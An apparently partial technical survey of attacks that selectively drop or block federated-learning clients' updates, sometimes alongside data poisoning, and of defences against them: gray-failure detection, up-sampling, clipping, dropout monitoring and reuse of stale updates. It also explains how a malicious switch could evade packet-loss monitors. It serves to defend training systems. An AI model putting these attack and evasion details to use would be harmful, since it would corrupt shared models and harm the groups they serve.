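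In Pluralis-8B, the training run that *Agora* describes, the machines that hand out work send more of it to faster participants and skip any that stop responding. This keeps training going when connections are slow, but an attacker could slow honest participants' connections so that more of the work goes to malicious participants.

The participants also average their models every 20 training steps. A machine that fails two of its last three averaging rounds shuts itself down. If it rejoins with an outdated copy of the model, as contributors usually do, it spends 500 steps catching up before its results count again. An attacker who makes a machine fail two of three rounds could therefore exclude its results from about 25 more rounds.

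This would be hard to notice, because machines left the run about 15 times a day (607 times in 40 days) without any known attack. But the attacker would have to affect many machines to do much harm. In tests on a model with about a billion parameters, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging.

The operator's own machines compute the averages, because a contributor who left mid-round would spoil part of the result. The connections to these machines are most worth protecting, and the operator can at least choose where its end of each connection is.

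### Faint faults in a data centre

A company that trains in its own data centre can own every machine, cable and switch on the path, so it can look for losses too small to detect from outside.

*SpraySense* (Krebs, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find gray failures, in which faulty equipment drops some packets but appears to work. The cause may be a dirty fibre connector or a failing transceiver. In a simulation with eight possible paths, a link that dropped 3% of its packets affected only 0.375% of a transfer but raised the 99th-percentile time for a data exchange by 14.7%. In most large training runs, one late transfer holds up all the other machines.

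The method is designed for networks with two layers of switches. Leaf switches connect to the machines, and spine switches connect the leaves to one another. The leaves spread each large transfer evenly across all the spines, so every spine should deliver about the same number of packets.

SpraySense checks this in four steps:

- The sending machine announces the size of the transfer.
- Its leaf switch selects one transfer at a time to measure and gives it top priority, so that other traffic does not disturb the even spread.
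- The receiving leaf counts the packets that arrive from each spine.
- It reports a fault if the count for any spine is too low.

The limit for each spine is

t = N/k − s√(N/k)

where N is the number of packets in the transfer, k is the number of spines and s sets how sensitive the test is.

Suppose a machine sends 448,000 packets across 64 spines. Each spine should deliver 7,000, and a link that drops 1.5% of them would leave one spine 105 short. If the leaf switch chose spines at random, the counts would typically vary by about 84 even without drops, so a shortfall of 105 would be weak evidence of a bad link. The switches in the experiments picked two spines at random and used the one with the shorter queue. This makes the counts much more even, so a shortfall of 105 stands out.

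A low count points to a fault on one of two links, either the one from the sending leaf to the spine or the one from the spine to the receiving leaf. A central monitor waits for a report about the same spine from a transfer that involves a different leaf. The faulty link is the one that appears in both reports.

In a test with eight spines, Krebs and colleagues made one link drop 1% of its packets. SpraySense detected the fault at the end of the first data exchange it affected, although packet rates at the switch looked normal. From their test results, they estimate that on a network with 64 spines and about 8,000 processors, SpraySense could detect a 1.5% loss within one training iteration of Meta's Llama-3 70B and a 0.5% loss within five. Using test packets instead would take about 3.5 million packets to detect the 1.5% loss and 31 million to detect the 0.5% loss.

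SpraySense is designed to detect broken equipment, and a malicious switch might evade it. The sending leaf switch marks the packets it measures, so a compromised spine switch could deliver those packets and drop others. An attacker can evade ping in the same way, by delivering its probes and dropping other traffic.

### Why this fails on the internet

SpraySense needs large, regular transfers. A phone has no control over how providers divide its traffic, and even if it could spread the 2,740 packets of a 4 MB update across 64 paths, each path would carry only about 43. A 1.5% loss on one path would then be less than one packet.

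The receiving leaf also needs the number of available paths, which it gets from its own routing table. A training server has no such information about the networks between it and a phone.

Krebs and colleagues assume a network that does not normally lose packets, so they treat every drop as a fault. Internet routers routinely drop packets when they are busy, and TCP slows down in response. The researchers say SpraySense cannot distinguish this expected loss from a gray failure.

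A company may also lose some control of the network if a training run outgrows one building. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that the largest clusters are already reaching that point. *multicluster training* quotes Scott Guthrie of Microsoft on combining data centres around the world through the company's own wide-area network.

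Other companies might not need a network like that. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions using only 2 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, and notes that existing internet connections between data centres can roughly provide this. A company that used such connections would save money but might again depend on other networks to deliver its updates.

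### Whose cooperation each defence needs

The table shows which defences a model owner can realistically obtain. The last column covers traffic that stays inside the data centre.

| Defence | Whose cooperation it needs | Phones | Hospitals or banks | Internet runs | Own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting lost packets | Both ends only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Locating the loss | Every router on the path | No | Only on a network they run | No | Yes |
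| SpraySense | The operator of the switches | No | No | No | Yes |
| Overlay | Both ends and the relay hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom needed |
| Origin validation and ASPA | Other autonomous systems | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not needed |
| BGPsec | Nearly all other autonomous systems | No | No | No | Not needed |
| SCION | The networks along the path | No | Yes, if they join a shared network | Rarely | Not needed |

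"Partly" means that the owner, or the cloud provider that holds the server's addresses, can publish the records other networks need but cannot make those networks check them.

The objection that owners do not control the network is therefore strongest for defences that need help from routers, and much weaker for end-to-end monitoring and overlays.

### What an owner can buy or build

The most complete protection is a private link over dark fibre, unused optical cable that a customer rents and connects to its own equipment. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a webinar advertisement, describes data centres joined by 83 kilometres of dark fibre, with a capacity of 136 terabits per second and a round-trip time of 0.9 milliseconds. Most of that time is light travelling through the glass.

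When a private link runs over a dedicated cable, no other company's router handles its packets. The cable's owner could disconnect it, but would find it much harder to remove one update and leave the rest. Some other private links run through a provider's switches, which could still drop selected packets. Both kinds of link are practical for connecting a few hospitals or data centres, but not a million phones.

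If one network provider drops training traffic, a second provider gets around this only if the two don't share a cable into the building or depend on the same larger network. Otherwise, an attacker at that shared point could block both.

If the servers are in several regions, a client that cannot reach one can try another. This helps against an attacker near one data centre, and a hijacker would have to divert traffic to several address blocks instead of one. It does not help against an attacker at the client's own provider. The servers also have to exchange the updates they receive, so the owner needs reliable links between them.

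An encrypted tunnel, such as a VPN, hides the traffic's content and destination from the network provider, but the provider can still drop the traffic. A tunnel helps most when it also carries a lot of other traffic. For example, a hospital that sends its email, medical images and model updates through one tunnel will complain within minutes if the provider blocks it.

In a service contract, a provider can promise a certain level of delivery and compensation if it falls short, but the contract does not stop it from dropping packets. A promise about average losses has the same weakness as a monitor on a busy link, because a few missing updates barely change the average. A better contract would count failed uploads for each client.

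Private fibre, a second provider and extra servers can prevent some kinds of dropping. Tunnels mainly hide traffic, and contracts mainly help the owner recover money afterwards.

### When the provider or its government is the attacker

Severi and colleagues suggest that a government or company might censor a minority language or change how a word-prediction model treats a competitor's name or a political movement. These cases are hypothetical, and the researchers give no example of anyone doing this to a training run.

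Related practices are well documented. Many governments order providers to block websites, and the thieves who attacked Celer Bridge diverted traffic meant for Amazon's addresses. Neither requires working out which clients matter to a model. That is the harder part of Severi and colleagues' attack, unless the clients' location already shows it.

Most commercial protections are weaker against a government. Two competing providers in the same country may have to obey the same order. The government could also ban a VPN or have a private cable disconnected. A server abroad is outside its control, but the client's connection to that server still starts inside the country.

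A government with authority over the model owner could order the owner to exclude certain clients, so it would not need to attack the network. Dropping updates makes more sense when the government controls the clients' providers but not the owner, for example when a foreign company trains a keyboard model on phones in the country. The company could allow several days for each upload, as Google's newer system does, but this helps only if the phone reaches a network outside the government's control before the deadline.

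## Defences at the server

A model owner who cannot change the network still decides which clients to invite, how long to wait for them and what to do when an update does not arrive. In a defence that Severi and colleagues call up-sampling, the server more often invites clients that help the target population, to make up for those an attacker has blocked.

### Up-sampling useful clients

The server first has to find these clients, using the attacker's method of scoring each client by how much the loss falls. Its scores are normally more accurate than those of an attacker facing encrypted traffic, because the server can read each client's update.

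The server then changes the odds of selection. Let n be the number of clients, s the number the server has identified as useful, and λ the up-sampling factor. In a single draw, each identified client has a probability of

λ / n

and every other client has a probability of

(n − λs) / (n² − sn)

With 60 clients, 15 of them identified, and a factor of 2, each identified client has a 2/60, or 1/30, chance of being chosen in a single draw. Each of the others has a chance of (60 − 30) / (3,600 − 900), or 1/90. Without the defence, every client would have a chance of 1/60. When the server draws ten different clients for a round, nearly five on average come from the 15, instead of 2.5.

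If an attacker blocks five of the 15 useful clients, the remaining ten supply about 3.1 updates per round with up-sampling. Without up-sampling, 1.7 would arrive under attack and 2.5 with no attack. Up-sampling by a factor of 2 can therefore make up for the loss of slightly less than half the useful clients.

### Results with and without poisoning

The table gives accuracy on one class of DBPedia articles and on the digit 0 in EMNIST, each held by 15 clients. The attacker blocked five clients on DBPedia and ten on EMNIST. In the poisoning tests, it also used as many malicious clients as it blocked.

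| Test | No attack | Dropping | Dropping, with up-sampling | Dropping and poisoning | Dropping and poisoning, with up-sampling and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, unencrypted | 87% | 17% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| DBPedia, encrypted | 87% | 22% | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| DBPedia, secure aggregation | 87% | 32% | 96% | 0% | 93% |
| EMNIST, unencrypted | 80% | 50% | 71% | 0% | 35% |
| EMNIST, encrypted | 80% | 76% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
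| EMNIST, secure aggregation | 80% | 76% | 84% | 0% | 63% |

On DBPedia, up-sampling more than reversed the attack's effect, because the model saw the target class more often than in normal training. The defence can therefore help a neglected group even without an attack. Accuracy on the other classes does not seem to have fallen, since overall accuracy with unencrypted traffic was 97%, compared with 96% without an attack.

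Up-sampling helped less on EMNIST when traffic was unencrypted, because the attacker could identify the clients that held the target digit and blocked two-thirds of them. Up-sampling the remaining five brought in about one useful update per round, compared with 1.5 in normal training. The defence did even worse when only nine clients held the digit and the attacker blocked six. Accuracy fell from 66% to 18%, and up-sampling raised it only to 44%.

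When traffic was encrypted, the attacker missed many of the useful clients on EMNIST. With up-sampling, accuracy averaged over three classes was higher than without an attack, by about six percentage points on EMNIST, 11 on FashionMNIST and 25 on DBPedia.

Neither up-sampling nor clipping alone was enough against dropping and poisoning together. On DBPedia with unencrypted traffic, clipping left accuracy at 0% and up-sampling raised it to only 3%. Clipping stops a few oversized updates from overwriting the model, and up-sampling brings in enough honest updates to outweigh the poisoned ones that remain.

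### When the server sees only sums

Some systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. In the usual design, as *DisAgg* explains, each client rounds its update to whole numbers and hides them with a mask. The server can remove the masks only by adding all the clients' messages together.

This protects the clients' privacy but removes the server's advantage over the attacker, since both now have to score clients from combined results. Pejó and colleagues found that a server can still use such scores to detect misbehaving clients and make training more stable.

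In Severi and colleagues' tests, secure aggregation made almost no difference to up-sampling on DBPedia. On EMNIST, it lowered accuracy with up-sampling from 89% to 84%. When only nine clients held the digit, it lowered accuracy from 76% to 67%, which was still about the same as the 66% that the model reached without an attack.

Small differences between these results may be due to chance. Secure aggregation does not affect the dropping attack itself, yet accuracy on DBPedia fell to 22% in one set of runs and 32% in the other.

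Secure aggregation also makes clipping harder. The server cannot see individual updates, so it cannot shrink them, and a malicious client could ignore an instruction to shrink its own. The table's results for clipping therefore apply only if the cryptographic protocol enforces the size limit.

### Weaknesses of up-sampling

The server needs examples from the target population, so the owner has to know in advance which groups to protect. A keyboard company can probably collect some text in a minority language, but a group of hospitals may have no shared records of a rare disease. An owner with plenty of examples could train on them directly, so up-sampling is most useful to an owner who has enough examples to test a model but too few to train one.

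The owner also cannot up-sample every client. With a factor of 2, the server can up-sample at most half of them, and the rest take part less often.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a way to choose clients when the server holds no examples. The server contacts more clients than it needs, and each one tests the current model on its own data and reports the loss. The clients with the highest losses then train. This would favour people the model serves badly, but a blocked client cannot report its loss and a malicious one can report a false figure. The server also returns to an earlier model if the average reported loss rises. Selective dropping could go undetected by this check, because the average leaves out the blocked clients.

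Up-sampling could also help the attacker find its targets. If the server favours 15 of 60 clients, each of them takes part in nearly one round in three, while the others take part in about one in nine. An attacker that can see the participants could identify most of the 15 within 30 rounds by counting how often each client appears, without needing the model or any examples of the target class. Severi and colleagues did not test this method.

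A malicious client might also try to look useful so that the server picks it more often. *ACE* (2024) presents an attack that raises a client's contribution score, which a server may use to reward participants. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) presents one attack that raises the attacker's own score and another that lowers a chosen client's. Both attacks worked in a range of experiments. Similar attacks on up-sampling could put a malicious client on the server's list or push an honest one off it.

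The malicious clients in Severi and colleagues' tests trained on wrongly labelled examples of the target class and did not try to make their updates look useful. A server that could read those updates would usually see the loss rise. A client planting a backdoor would be harder to catch, because it could also improve the model on ordinary examples.

If the attacker blocks every client that holds the target data, up-sampling achieves nothing, however high the factor.

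### Clients that repeatedly fail to report

The server can look for selective dropping in its own records of which clients report. In a 200-round run with ten of 60 clients per round, a client blocked after round 30 misses all of its roughly 28 selections in the remaining 170 rounds. If natural dropout is 10% and each failure is independent, the chance of this happening without an attack is

0.1²⁸ = 10⁻²⁸

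The server can raise an alarm after five failures in a row instead of waiting for 28. A false alarm would then occur in about 2% of runs. A blocked client would reach five failures after about 30 rounds, which leaves the owner 140 rounds to respond.

An attacker could break up a client's streak of failed updates by letting half of them through. The client would then miss about 14 of its 28 turns, which natural dropout would cause only about once in ten million cases. The server should therefore count each client's total failures as well as its longest streak.

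These calculations make natural failures look rarer than they are, because real absences come in long stretches. *Discount Yourself* (2026) cites smartphone records in which 30% of devices never met the usual conditions for training. Among the phones that met them at least 5% of the time, outages lasted 7.6 hours. At two or three minutes per round, 170 rounds take about six to eight hours, so one ordinary outage could account for nearly all 28 failures.

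The server can avoid much of this confusion by picking only clients that have just contacted it to say they are ready, as Google's 2019 system did. A phone that receives the model and then fails to upload 28 times is much more suspicious than one that is switched off. But the attacker could also block the phone's first message, so that it appears switched off.

*Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026) describes FeLiX, a system in which clients report changes in their availability and the server checks on those it has not seen recently. A client that disappears without warning would be noticeable, but a sudden loss of signal would look the same as an attack.

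With millions of phones, each may take part only once, so no phone has a record to examine. The owner could instead count failures by internet provider or language setting. Suppose three of the 300 phones in each round use one provider. Over 30 rounds, the server picks 90 of that provider's phones, of which about nine would normally fail. If the provider blocked half of them, about 50 would fail. This method works only if the owner chooses the right groups to compare, and it requires keeping more information about users. Secure aggregation does not prevent this counting, because it does not hide which phones reported to the server.

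Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, recommend participation records for a different purpose, which is to limit the influence of malicious clients that take part unusually often. If f of N clients are malicious, and malicious and honest clients take part with probabilities p_B and p_H, the expected malicious share of a round is about

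f p_B / (f p_B + (N − f) p_H)

If 12 of 60 clients are malicious and an attacker on the network blocks half the honest ones, the malicious share of the clients still reaching the server rises from a fifth to a third.

Maric and Abbas suggest that the server postpone its update when too few clients report for its robust aggregation rule to work. This prevents malicious clients from dominating a small round, but an attacker who can block enough clients could stop training altogether.

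### Reusing a client's last update

When a client does not report, the server can reuse the last update it received from that client. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability*, introduced a method called MIFA that does this in every round:

new model = old model + learning rate × mean of every client's latest update

With 60 clients and ten reporting per round, the mean includes ten new updates and up to 50 old ones. Severi and colleagues' attacker watches encrypted traffic for 30 rounds. By then, more than 99% of clients will have reported at least once, so the server would nearly always have an old update to reuse. If an attacker knew which clients to block from the start, the server would have no old updates from them.

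A server would need 4 terabytes to store a 4 MB update for each of a million phones. Gu and colleagues suggest that each client could instead store its own last update and send only the difference between that and the new one. The server then needs to store only the average.

They describe MIFA as able to handle even "adversarial" absences, but their proof limits how long a client can be away. Every client must report in the first round, and for the simplest class of problems, no later absence can exceed a fixed allowance plus one round for every 40 rounds of training. A client blocked for the last 170 rounds of a 200-round run would need an allowance of at least 165 rounds. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues point out in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) that for more complex problems, such as training neural networks, MIFA's guarantee requires a fixed limit on absences.

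The experiments were also milder than "adversarial" suggests. According to *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), they used 100 devices whose availability was random.

Old updates become less useful as the model changes. *FedSteer* (Zhang, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of reusing them with 100 clients. Half the clients took part in 4% of rounds and the other half in 16%. In the hardest test, only ten clients held examples from half of the classes. The table gives the final accuracy on EMNIST.

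| Method | Treatment of absent clients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | Ignores them | 31.4% |
| MIFA | Reuses their last updates unchanged | 24.3% |
| FedVARP | Uses their last updates to correct the average | 28.1% |
| FedStale | Does the same, but gives old updates less weight | 30.9% |
| FedSteer | Estimates what their updates would be now | 55.1% to 62.0% |
| Full participation | No clients are absent | 74.7% |

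Reusing absent clients' old updates was worse than ignoring those clients, unless the server adjusted the updates for changes in the model. In an easier test, where 30 clients held the rarer classes, FedVARP and FedStale did slightly better than ordinary averaging, but MIFA still did far worse.

FedSteer describes each client's update as a mixture of the updates from a small core group, which had ten members in this test. When a client is absent, the server applies the same mixture to the core group's latest updates. This might help against selective dropping if some core clients hold the target data and the attacker has not blocked them. If the attacker has blocked every core client that holds the target data, the server has no recent information about the target class. FedSteer also has to read individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

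Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, protect against poisoning by storing information from absent clients. In their tests, five of 25 clients were malicious and as few as 10% took part in a round, so malicious clients could easily form a majority of the participants. Their method, DeMoA, applies a robust aggregation rule to stored values from all 25 clients, so the malicious ones are always a minority. It remained stable in most tests, while methods that used only the current round's updates collapsed early in training.

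However, DeMoA would gradually forget a blocked client. In each round that a client misses, the server multiplies its stored value by 1 − αp, where α controls how quickly new information replaces old and p is the client's chance of taking part in a round. If α is 0.9 and p is 0.1, less than 1% of the value remains after 50 missed rounds.

The malicious clients in these experiments sent harmful updates, but clients were still absent at random. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested any of these methods against an attacker who chooses which clients to block. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* tested deliberate blocking and found that jamming the 50 vehicles with the most accurate models reduced the lowest accuracy of any vehicle from 70.3% to 56.0%. But the vehicles had no central server, and the study did not test a defence.

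Newer mathematical guarantees do not cover permanent blocking either. Xiang and colleagues' method allows clients to disappear for a while, but each must be available for some minimum share of every period. *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* (2025) requires every client to have a nonzero chance of taking part.

Some condition like this is unavoidable. Xiang and colleagues give the example of two clients, one with data best fit by a parameter value of 0 and the other by 100, so the best shared value is 50. If an attacker blocks the second client from the start, no algorithm can determine whether the best value for that client's data is 100 or −100.

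### Retries and new clients

The server can learn from a blocked client's current data only if it receives a new update from that client. If an upload fails, the app can save the update and try again over another connection, such as mobile data or the Wi-Fi at the user's workplace. With 10% natural dropout and independent failures, two attempts in a row would fail only 1% of the time, so an app that changed connections after two failures would rarely use mobile data unnecessarily.

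A retry may arrive after the round has closed. If the server held every round open, one blocked client could delay everyone, as Shuvo and colleagues found when they jammed synchronous training. The server could instead use the update in a later round with less weight, because the client computed it from an older model. A client with plenty of battery could also download the current model over the new connection and train again.

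If no connection works, the owner can look for other people with similar data. Severi and colleagues suggest recruiting new clients from populations that the model serves badly, but they do not test this. Recruits are most useful if they connect through different networks. For example, if a provider blocks speakers of a minority language in one region, the owner could recruit speakers who live elsewhere.

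An attacker who scores clients from encrypted traffic would need time to identify the recruits. If that took another 30 rounds, a recruit that joins one round in six would have contributed about five updates by then. An attacker who chooses targets by location could block local recruits immediately.

The owner usually cannot see what data a new client holds, so it might have to rely on a keyboard's language setting or the client's own report. An attacker could enrol malicious devices with the chosen language setting, so clipping matters more when the owner recruits from a small population.

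Hospitals are much harder to recruit than phones. If only three hospitals treat a rare disease and an attacker blocks all three, the owner has no others to recruit and must find another way to receive the hospitals' updates.
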